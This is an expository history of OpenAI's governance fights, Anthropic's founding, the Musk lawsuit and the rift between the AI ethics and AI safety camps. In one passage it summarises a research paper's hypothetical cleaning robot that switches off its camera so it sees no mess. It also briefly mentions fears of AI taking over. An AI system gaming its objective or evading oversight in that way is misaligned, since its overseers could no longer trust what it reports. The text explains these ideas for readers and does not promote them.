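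These commitments can conflict, because if OpenAI helps the leader, the leader loses a competitor and may end up with a monopoly. In that case the Charter in effect puts safety first, provided that the leader has good values, but OpenAI decides whether the leader meets that condition.

The founders often cited the fear of an accident and the fear of a monopoly in the same message, so their motives can't really be separated, though their arguments can be where the two fears called for different actions. On openness and on helping a rival, they said they would accept more concentrated power in return for safety. The 2017 dispute was about power, because a better-designed machine would not have resolved the objection to Musk's control. Neither fear explains everything the founders did. Altman also wanted to be chief executive, Musk wanted to be in charge, and all of them wanted their own project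 to win.

### A cap on profits and a new rival

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors but remained under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. This contractual arrangement resembled Bostrom's proposal for sharing enormous profits. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

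The cap limited investors' returns, but OpenAI still depended on their money. In 2016 Musk had felt "nauseous" at a draft agreement requiring OpenAI to promote Microsoft's cloud service in return for cheap computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and billions more later.

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. They founded Anthropic in 2021. He has said they left over how to develop AI safely and whether they could trust OpenAI's leaders, not because of the Microsoft deal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. It later set up a trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic but can appoint a growing number of its directors.

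Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round for Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Amazon and Google invested later, so Anthropic came to depend in part on Google, the company OpenAI had set out to counter. Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a leading laboratory could be careful, but they also added another competitor to the race that OpenAI's Charter had warned about.

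### Why the board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the non-profit's six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples. Reuters soon reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery that might threaten humanity, and many commentators described the dismissal as a revolt by safety advocates against a reckless chief executive. That explanation was plausible because Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism and Sutskever led work on controlling superintelligence.

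The documented reasons for Sam Altman's removal are mostly about honesty. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI's next board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found a breakdown of trust, and no sign that the directors had acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only that summary, after Altman had returned.

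In May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

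Safety was still part of the dispute, because directors who could not trust what Altman told them could not properly oversee safety. Their concern was closer to the one Sutskever and Brockman had raised about Altman in 2017 than to alarm over one dangerous model, although Brockman took Altman's side this time and resigned.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal and signed their letter. Within five days Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could take most of the organisation elsewhere. Sutskever testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have put OpenAI under the leadership of people who had left it.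 In 2024 he founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In October 2022 he had complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch". Investors would probably have funded new AI companies after ChatGPT's success anyway, but Musk and Altman had long disagreed about who should control OpenAI.

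### The fight over restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. The company would become an ordinary public benefit corporation, and the non-profit would concentrate on charity in areas such as health, education and science. According to TechBriefly (2025), OpenAI had a financial reason to hurry, because investors' money would become debt if the company did not convert within two years.

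California charities objected in January. San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that OpenAI held its assets in trust for the public. When non-profit health insurers in the state became businesses, the value of their assets went to new charitable foundations, and the coalition wanted the same for OpenAI. In April about 60 groups, including the California Teamsters union, asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to have OpenAI's assets valued and to make it transfer that value to independent non-profits. The San Francisco Foundation estimated that the assets were worth more than $300 billion.

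Two weeks later, former OpenAI employees joined AI researchers and legal scholars in a separate appeal. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted Altman's first email to Musk and described OpenAI as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. Its signatories wanted the non-profit to keep control of the technology because, they argued, no payment could replace the ability to stop a dangerous release. Fortune noted that the charities and unions had concentrated on fair payment for the assets. This was a difference of emphasis, because their petition also accused OpenAI of "subverting its charitable mission to advance safe artificial intelligence", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

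The two groups opposed the same plan but disagreed on what should replace it. In May OpenAI gave way and said that the non-profit would stay in control. This met the safety researchers' main demand but not that of the charities, who still wanted the assets in a trust. Fred Blackwell, the head of the San Francisco Foundation, wanted it "completely separate from any for-profit interests". Such a trust would have money and independence, but it would lack the controlling non-profit's authority over OpenAI's models. The non-profit's directors, however, also have to think about the business. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

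The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted a revised plan in October 2025, after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with what had gone before:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
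| Non-profit's control | Management of the company | None | Safety decisions, and appointing directors |
| Does the non-profit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to help a safer rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept with the Charter |
| Non-profit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, with possible extra shares but no cap on investors' profits |

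Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is barred from sitting on the company's board. At the time, every other non-profit director sat on both boards, so the non-profit was largely supervising itself. The non-profit will also receive more shares if the company's share price grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed.

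Safety researchers got more of what they had asked for than the charities did. The researchers called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The charities kept pressing for an independent valuation. In July 2026, they asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the legal risks of its structure before it sold shares to the public, as they explained in Fortune (2026).

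Some evidence suggests that the committee does its job. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and that nobody had resisted. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no sign in September that the committee had its own staff. At that point, OpenAI had not yet named the second director who must serve only the non-profit, and no one had disclosed whether the committee knew about the warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face.

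In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles. In them it warned that a few companies might come to control superintelligence, much as its founders had warned about Google, but it omitted the Charter's promise to help a safer rival. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reported that the principles replaced the Charter. That account is incomplete, because OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to keep using the Charter. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the promise still stands and to explain how the company would carry it out.

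### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He wanted damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. His lawyer dismissed the settlement with the two states as a "hastily arranged deal". OpenAI replied that Musk had given the money without conditions and was trying to sabotage a competitor. Musk's own emails weakened his case by showing that he had wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI, although his mixed motives do not determine whether OpenAI kept its promises to the public.

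At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). The restructuring limited the power of a non-profit that Altman had said was created partly out of fear of Google.

The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because it found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to reach its verdict on 18 May, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. The deadlines for his three claims had fallen between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

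Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for that finding. That summer xAI took a separate case to the same court, over trade secrets it says OpenAI stole.

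## How did AI ethics and AI safety become separate camps?

In June 2016, six months after OpenAI's founding, two publications set out different agendas for people worried about AI. One was a technical paper on AI accidents by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The other was a newspaper article by Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of technology. By 2022 each agenda had its own conferences, funders and vocabulary, and many people working on one distrusted those working on the other.

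In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to make accident risk an ordinary subject for engineers. Most public discussion was about superintelligence, which they thought led to needless speculation, so they wrote about an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that was quicker than going round it, or switch off its camera so that it saw no mess. It could not ask people about every object, so it might throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers. While learning, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory, a problem called distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from.

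The researchers strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and economic effects, and expected "fruitful intersection" between that work and their own. But they limited their paper to unintended harm from poor design, so it did not cover who owned the robot or what happened to the people who used to clean the office.

Crawford made the distraction argument in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars while companies were already using systems that discriminated. One of her examples was software that estimated whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants (New York Times, 2016, excerpt). The software's maker kept the formula secret, so judges could do little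 to check it.

The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. Someone therefore has to choose between the standards, even with better engineering.

Crawford also tried to explain why some people worried more about superintelligence. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she called the loudest voices in that debate "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat might be a machine at the top of the food chain. This may explain who noticed which danger first, but it isn't evidence for or against either danger.

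In October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo developed the argument in *Nature*, calling for researchers to study AI systems together with the institutions that use them (Crawford and Calo 2016). Their clearest example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending people with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further care. An engineer could treat this as a fault in the data, but Crawford and Calo also wanted someone to examine the hospital rules and insurance policies that had shaped the records.

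They thought existing ways of designing values into technology were useful but usually assumed that somebody would build the system. Those methods gave little help in deciding whether to build it. They ended by asking governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on the kind of research they wanted, so the argument was about money from the start.

### The ethics camp gets its institutions

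Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, had already written a report on AI's social effects for the White House's science office, according to Crawford's list of publications. In November 2017 they opened the AI Now Institute at New York University, with the American Civil Liberties Union as a partner. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* quotes Crawford as saying at the launch that powerful new tools were "deeply connected to power". Both founders still worked for large technology companies, so the ethics camp, like the safety camp, began partly inside the industry.

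A series of small workshops on fairness in machine learning grew into a full conference in February 2018. Its organisers later renamed it FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was the best-known paper from that first meeting. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had built an art installation that tracked people's faces, and found that its software did not seem to work reliably on darker skin. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Stanford, collected more than 1,200 photographs, sorted them by skin tone with a dermatologist's help, and used them to test three commercial programs that predicted a person's gender.

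The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but about 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. For women with the darkest skin, two of the programs were wrong almost half the time, little better than random guessing. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two standard collections of test photographs, so a company could test its product on them and miss the problem.

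*Gender Shades* made an argument about reliability, and the fault it found was close to distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues had illustrated that problem with speech software that misheard unfamiliar accents. IBM responded with the usual engineering fix, a new model trained on more balanced data. But a program that recognises everyone equally well may also be more useful to a police force that wants to track people. By 2020 the finding about errors had become part of an argument about whether anyone should sell facial recognition. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition that year, a decision that *Quartz* traced partly to *Gender Shades*.

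### Design or ownership?

Some critics thought that even talk of ethics could distract from power. The Center for Humane Technology, which former Google employee Tristan Harris co-founded in 2018, campaigned against apps that kept people hooked. In the Guardian essay *Why Silicon Valley can’t fix itself*, Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel noted that the center's advisers included a technology investor and the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, and that its main remedy was better design.

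Tarnoff and Weigel thought this got the cause wrong. In a passage quoted on MetaFilter in *Nothing to lose but their personal data siphons* (runcifex, 2018), they blamed the "small handful of corporations" that owned people's digital lives and mined them for profit. In their view, the problem was ownership and required collective, political action, but the Center had turned it into a matter of personal health. Facebook could adopt the Center's language without giving up anything important. Mark Zuckerberg had already promised that time on Facebook would be "time well spent", and a company can still make money from shorter visits if it learns more from each one.

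The charge was fair about the Center's early programme, though redesigning an app is much faster than changing who owns it, and helping a teenager sleep better is still a benefit. It also applied well beyond the Center. *Concrete Problems* treated accidents as a matter of design. Much research on fairness took a similar approach and tried to adjust a model until its errors fell evenly on different groups. Tarnoff and Weigel's objection therefore divided the ethics camp between people who wanted to repair such systems and people who wanted to take decisions about them away from the companies.

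### Who paid

Effective altruists paid for much of the safety camp's growth. Their largest foundation, Open Philanthropy, distributed the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to start a centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 the foundation gave $55 million to found a think tank on technology and security at Georgetown University.

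The group was close-knit. *Concrete Problems* thanks Karnofsky, his colleague Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism. It also acknowledges a grant to Paul Christiano, one of its authors, from the Future of Life Institute, whose research programme relied on a $10 million gift from Musk. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Christiano and Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties helped a small field organise quickly but also gave outsiders reason to see it as a clique.

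The ethics camp had rich donors too. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks political funding, lists the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network among AI Now's supporters. In 2017, Pierre Omidyar's network and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided most of a $27 million fund for AI ethics. Altman had wanted five people to govern OpenAI's technology, and three of them, Musk, Moskovitz and Omidyar, funded research on AI's possible effects on society, though they funded different parts of it.

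### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they wrote a paper about large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit least from these models. Residents of the Maldives, for example, might lose their homes to the sea while companies built huge models for English and none for Dhivehi, the local language.

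"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that text collected from the internet over-represents the people who write most there, and that such collections had grown too large for anyone to document. The paper called a model trained on this text a "stochastic parrot" because it joins up likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning and may trust the result too much. The paper recommended that researchers weigh these drawbacks before building a model, and choose and describe its data with care.

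The paper combined a reliability argument with a power critique, and it was not an attack on the safety camp. People who feared a race towards superintelligence also had reasons to want fewer giant models. However, someone who thinks a language model only imitates has little reason to fear that a bigger one will escape control. Language models have since become far more capable, which has weakened the claim that they only imitate but not the points about energy, data and misplaced trust.

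Before publication, Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google could not meet them. She also complained to an internal mailing list for women in AI research that the company's diversity work achieved nothing. On 2 December 2020, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately and cited her message to the list.

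Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had chosen to resign when Google would not accept her conditions. Gebru said Google had fired her. Her colleagues said the company often approved papers at short notice.

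Both accounts agree that Google asked her to take back or disown a criticism of a technology it was developing, and that Google decided she would leave that day. Whether her conditions amounted to an offer to resign is partly a question of employment law. Dean's complaint about missing research may have been sound, but the conference's reviewers could have judged that, and they accepted the paper. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the episode had made staff feel. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

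Gebru left Google the same month that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but they drew different lessons from their quarrels with large laboratories. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round to build its own advanced models. A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) so that researchers could work outside the companies. It started with $3.7 million from foundations, including one linked to Mitch Kapor, who had helped fund CPSR. The two sums don't measure how much donors cared about each cause, since Anthropic had to buy computing power and its investors hoped for a return.

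After 2020 the ethics camp's critique of power became more explicit. In December 2021 Crawford co-wrote *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) with economists, computer scientists and political theorists. They argued that the prevailing aim of building machines to outperform people in more and more fields tended to concentrate power and decisions in "an engineering elite". On this view the industry's goal was the problem, even when its products worked.

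### What each camp held against the other

The camps differed in more than their subjects:

| | Ethics camp | Safety camp |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | Computer science, law, sociology, critical theory, the study of science and technology | Computer science, mathematics, philosophy |
| Funders | Ford, Omidyar, Open Society and similar foundations, universities, some technology companies | Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist donors, AI companies |
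| Venues | FAccT and similar conferences, law reviews, newspapers | Machine learning conferences, company reports, forums such as LessWrong |
| Usual evidence | Audits of systems in use, legal and historical research | Theory, experiments on models, forecasts from trends |
| Usual explanation of failure | A system repeats and spreads existing injustice | A system pursues the wrong goal, or its makers cannot supervise it |

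The two camps' disagreement over evidence was hard to settle. Buolamwini and Gebru could test three products and report how often they failed, but nobody can collect error rates for a catastrophe that has not happened. Safety researchers had to reason from theory, small experiments and trends, and they argued that proof might come too late to be useful.

Ethics researchers complained that the safety camp ignored people whom AI was already harming and dismissed the expertise of those who studied them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a prominent member of the safety camp, partly agreed. He wrote in August 2022 that some people working on long-term policy ignored, minimized or simply didn't consider present harms, Vox reported. Ethics researchers also thought that the safety camp seldom explained how an AI would kill everyone, and that existential risk appealed to elites because little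 else about AI was likely to hurt them. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, an essay on the quarrel, collects several of these complaints, along with the charge that safety's donors and recruiters were crowding out other work.

Gebru added an argument about power in *Wired* in November 2022, just after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruism and an investor in Anthropic. She argued that money meant to make AI safe was funding companies to build the systems its donors feared. This criticism did not depend on whether existential risk was real, and some safety researchers shared it.

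The safety camp's main complaint was that ethicists rejected the possibility of uncontrollable AI without a good argument. People who raised that possibility faced mockery and feared for their careers, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). Safety researchers thought that working only on bias would be futile if the danger was real. They also found some of the ethicists' demands too vague to carry out, since an engineer cannot easily turn a call for justice into a change to a model.

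Many in the safety camp also suspected that companies kept ethics teams for public relations, and ethics researchers had often said so themselves. Whittaker, who had left Google by then, joked in 2020 that she had an AI ethics joke but needed approval from the publicists, the lawyers and the Pentagon to tell it. Safety researchers inside the laboratories faced the same suspicion. Vox noted that some of their colleagues accused them of helping to build more powerful systems with better publicity.

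Different ideas of good manners made relations between the two camps worse. The essay on binary thinking mentions safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. The researchers may have considered this normal, but the people they asked felt interrogated.

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that he had until lately thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thinks the hostility was lopsided, with ethicists often telling safety researchers to stop talking and safety researchers rarely objecting to ethicists' actual work. Häggström acknowledges that he belongs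 to the safety camp, and he did not count the statements systematically. Even if he is right, ethicists who believed they were losing money and attention to safety researchers had more reason to object than safety researchers did.

### Three attempts at reconciliation

People had tried to end the division before it became so bitter. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed research centres at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the split between near-term and long-term work was a mistake. They said that both sides needed systems people could understand and rely on, and that the rules and habits societies adopted for existing AI would affect how those societies handled more powerful systems.

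A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels themselves. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* they separated four questions that the labels combined: whether the research concerned present or future abilities, whether its effects would come soon or last a long time, how certain those effects were, and how extreme. Mass surveillance, for example, fits neither label, because governments can carry it out with existing technology but its effects may be severe and last for generations.

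In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a political solution based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For instance, both camps could support independent audits, one camp to look for discrimination and the other to look for dangerous abilities. CPSR's technical case against missile defence had rested on a similar agreement.

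All three proposals treated the quarrel largely as a misunderstanding about time and priorities. They were partly right, and Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions are still clearer than the labels they were meant to replace. But after 2020 the ethics camp objected mainly to who employed the researchers, who paid them and whose warnings companies took seriously. None of the four questions covers control of the technology or of the research budget. Most of the six authors also had ties to Oxford or Cambridge centres that worked on long-term risk, which probably made it harder for them to persuade people who distrusted such centres. An agreement on audits would not have removed that distrust or settled who would conduct the audits.

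### Measuring the gap

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the division by looking at who wrote papers together. They began with about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected possible ethics and safety papers by keyword, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They reported that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same camp. According to the abstract, about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps.

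The first figure points to a real separation, since random pairing between two camps of about equal size would keep only about half of the ties within a camp. But the study exaggerates how separate the people were. It classified papers by the keywords they contained, and authors by their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, it counted 51% as "mixed" because they had used terms from both lists.

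Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as ties between people who worked exclusively on one subject, but their own definitions rule this out. About 17% of the ties in the calculation cross between the camps, and a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have written a paper together, because its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. The published percentages add up only if every author is placed in one of two camps, so they seem to have assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards. Part of the result is then automatic, because co-authors share their paper's keywords, which push both of them towards the same label.

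The claim about bridging links is weaker still. In the detailed results the 5% are authors, not papers, and the most connected 5% lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the shortest routes in this network run through a few prolific people, whichever two groups one tries to connect. Safety and ethics authors were harder to link than expected by chance, with 16.9% of such pairs connected within five steps rather than 21.5%. But ethics authors were linked even less closely to one another than to safety authors, with only 15% of pairs connected within five steps.

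This makes sense because the study's ethics keywords included "fairness metrics" and "copyright" as well as "digital colonialism" and "labor rights". A sociologist who opposes police surveillance and an engineer who evens out the errors of a lending program would both belong to the ethics camp, although only the sociologist is clearly making a power critique. The safety keywords included "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom", which are about competition between states or companies.

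## What did the two camps quarrel about in 2023, and was either right about distraction?

The quarrel between the ethics camp and the safety camp became front-page news in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and on 14 March it released a stronger model, GPT-4. Over the next eleven weeks, the safety camp published two open statements about the dangers of such systems, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, left Google to warn about them. Ethics researchers objected each time, mostly with the distraction argument that Kate Crawford had made in 2016.

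### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, is dated 22 March and was published about a week later. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of very large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop other AI research or remove products from the market.

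More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, also signed. The total eventually reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. A pause would have given Musk's new company, xAI, time to catch up.

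The letter contained a power critique. Its signatories wrote that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The first work in their notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. The paper's authors objected to the letter. Margaret Mitchell, who had moved to Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also said that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

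On 31 March, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" made people trust chatbots too much and shifted responsibility from the builders to the machine. They said companies were already exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading, and power was gathering in a few hands. They also rejected the letter's talk of helping society to "adapt". They saw the race to build bigger models as a series of choices that companies made for profit and that regulation could change.

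The four overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and some of their proposals would apply to systems already in use. But the letter did not mention the workers who filter disturbing material out of chatbots' answers or the artists whose work companies had copied, and it proposed nothing that would change who owned the technology.

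The two documents had a good deal in common:

| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | No training for at least six months | Rules on companies' choices, with no call for a pause |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same |
| Openness | Outside audits, tracking of computing power | Disclosure of training data and model designs |
| Harm | Legal liability | Builders accountable for what their products produce |
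| Who should decide | Regulators and independent experts | The people most affected, such as immigrants, gig workers and artists |

A legislator could have drafted a bill from the middle three rows, and it would have been the kind of agreement Stix and Maas proposed in 2021. But each side's reasons mattered, because they affect whom a new regulator hires and which problems it studies first. The reply argued that academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money should not make these decisions either.

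Some groups did cooperate. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against computerised risk scores in California's courts. They asked for three US policies, including licensing, to deal with both present and future harms.

### Hinton and the earlier critics at Google

Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, announced on 1 May that he was leaving Google after ten years. On Twitter that day, he denied that he had left so that he could criticise the company. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless gives freedom to criticise Google as his main reason for leaving.

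That week a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru and others who had criticised Google from inside. He answered that their concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own fear that machines would become more intelligent than people and take over. In response, Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests at Google before she left, told *Fast Company* that Hinton had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took real risks much earlier in their careers. She also found it stunning that anyone would deny that the harms AI was already doing to black people, women and poorly paid workers could be existential for them.

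Hinton and Whittaker disagreed about how bad the dangers were and about loyalty among colleagues. On the dangers, Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to the whole species, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the lives of particular people. In August Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention but were still a smaller threat to humanity. Even if he was right about superintelligence, that did not answer Whittaker's complaint about loyalty. His praise for Google probably made things worse, because she objected to how the company treated its critics.

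### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

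The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction or call for any specific action. People could therefore sign it even if they disagreed about a pause, and executives could sign without committing their companies to anything. Two weeks earlier, Altman had asked Congress to license developers of the most powerful models, and critics suspected that talk of extinction would help the companies shape the rules.

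Gebru told a digital rights conference in June that the people issuing such warnings were the ones investing heavily in AI companies, and she considered the warnings a diversion. Whittaker compared them to a ghost story. An editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that "AI doomsday" talk encouraged countries to race each other and let a small group of executives dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

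However, companies also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, the head of the language-model company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. Meta published the weights of its models and stood to lose from strict rules on powerful systems. Companies could therefore have a commercial motive for taking either side, so such motives cannot show which side was right.

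### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, also tried to explain why so many people in Silicon Valley cared about superintelligence. They traced the interest to seven related outlooks, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to enhance themselves, and cosmists, like Extropians, look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Longtermists think our effect on the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

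In June 2023, Torres argued in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that people who promise an AI utopia and people who predict doom share intellectual origins. Gebru and Torres developed this argument into a paper in 2024. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They argue that the movement's prejudices survive among people building AGI, that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that words like "safety" help the builders avoid accountability.

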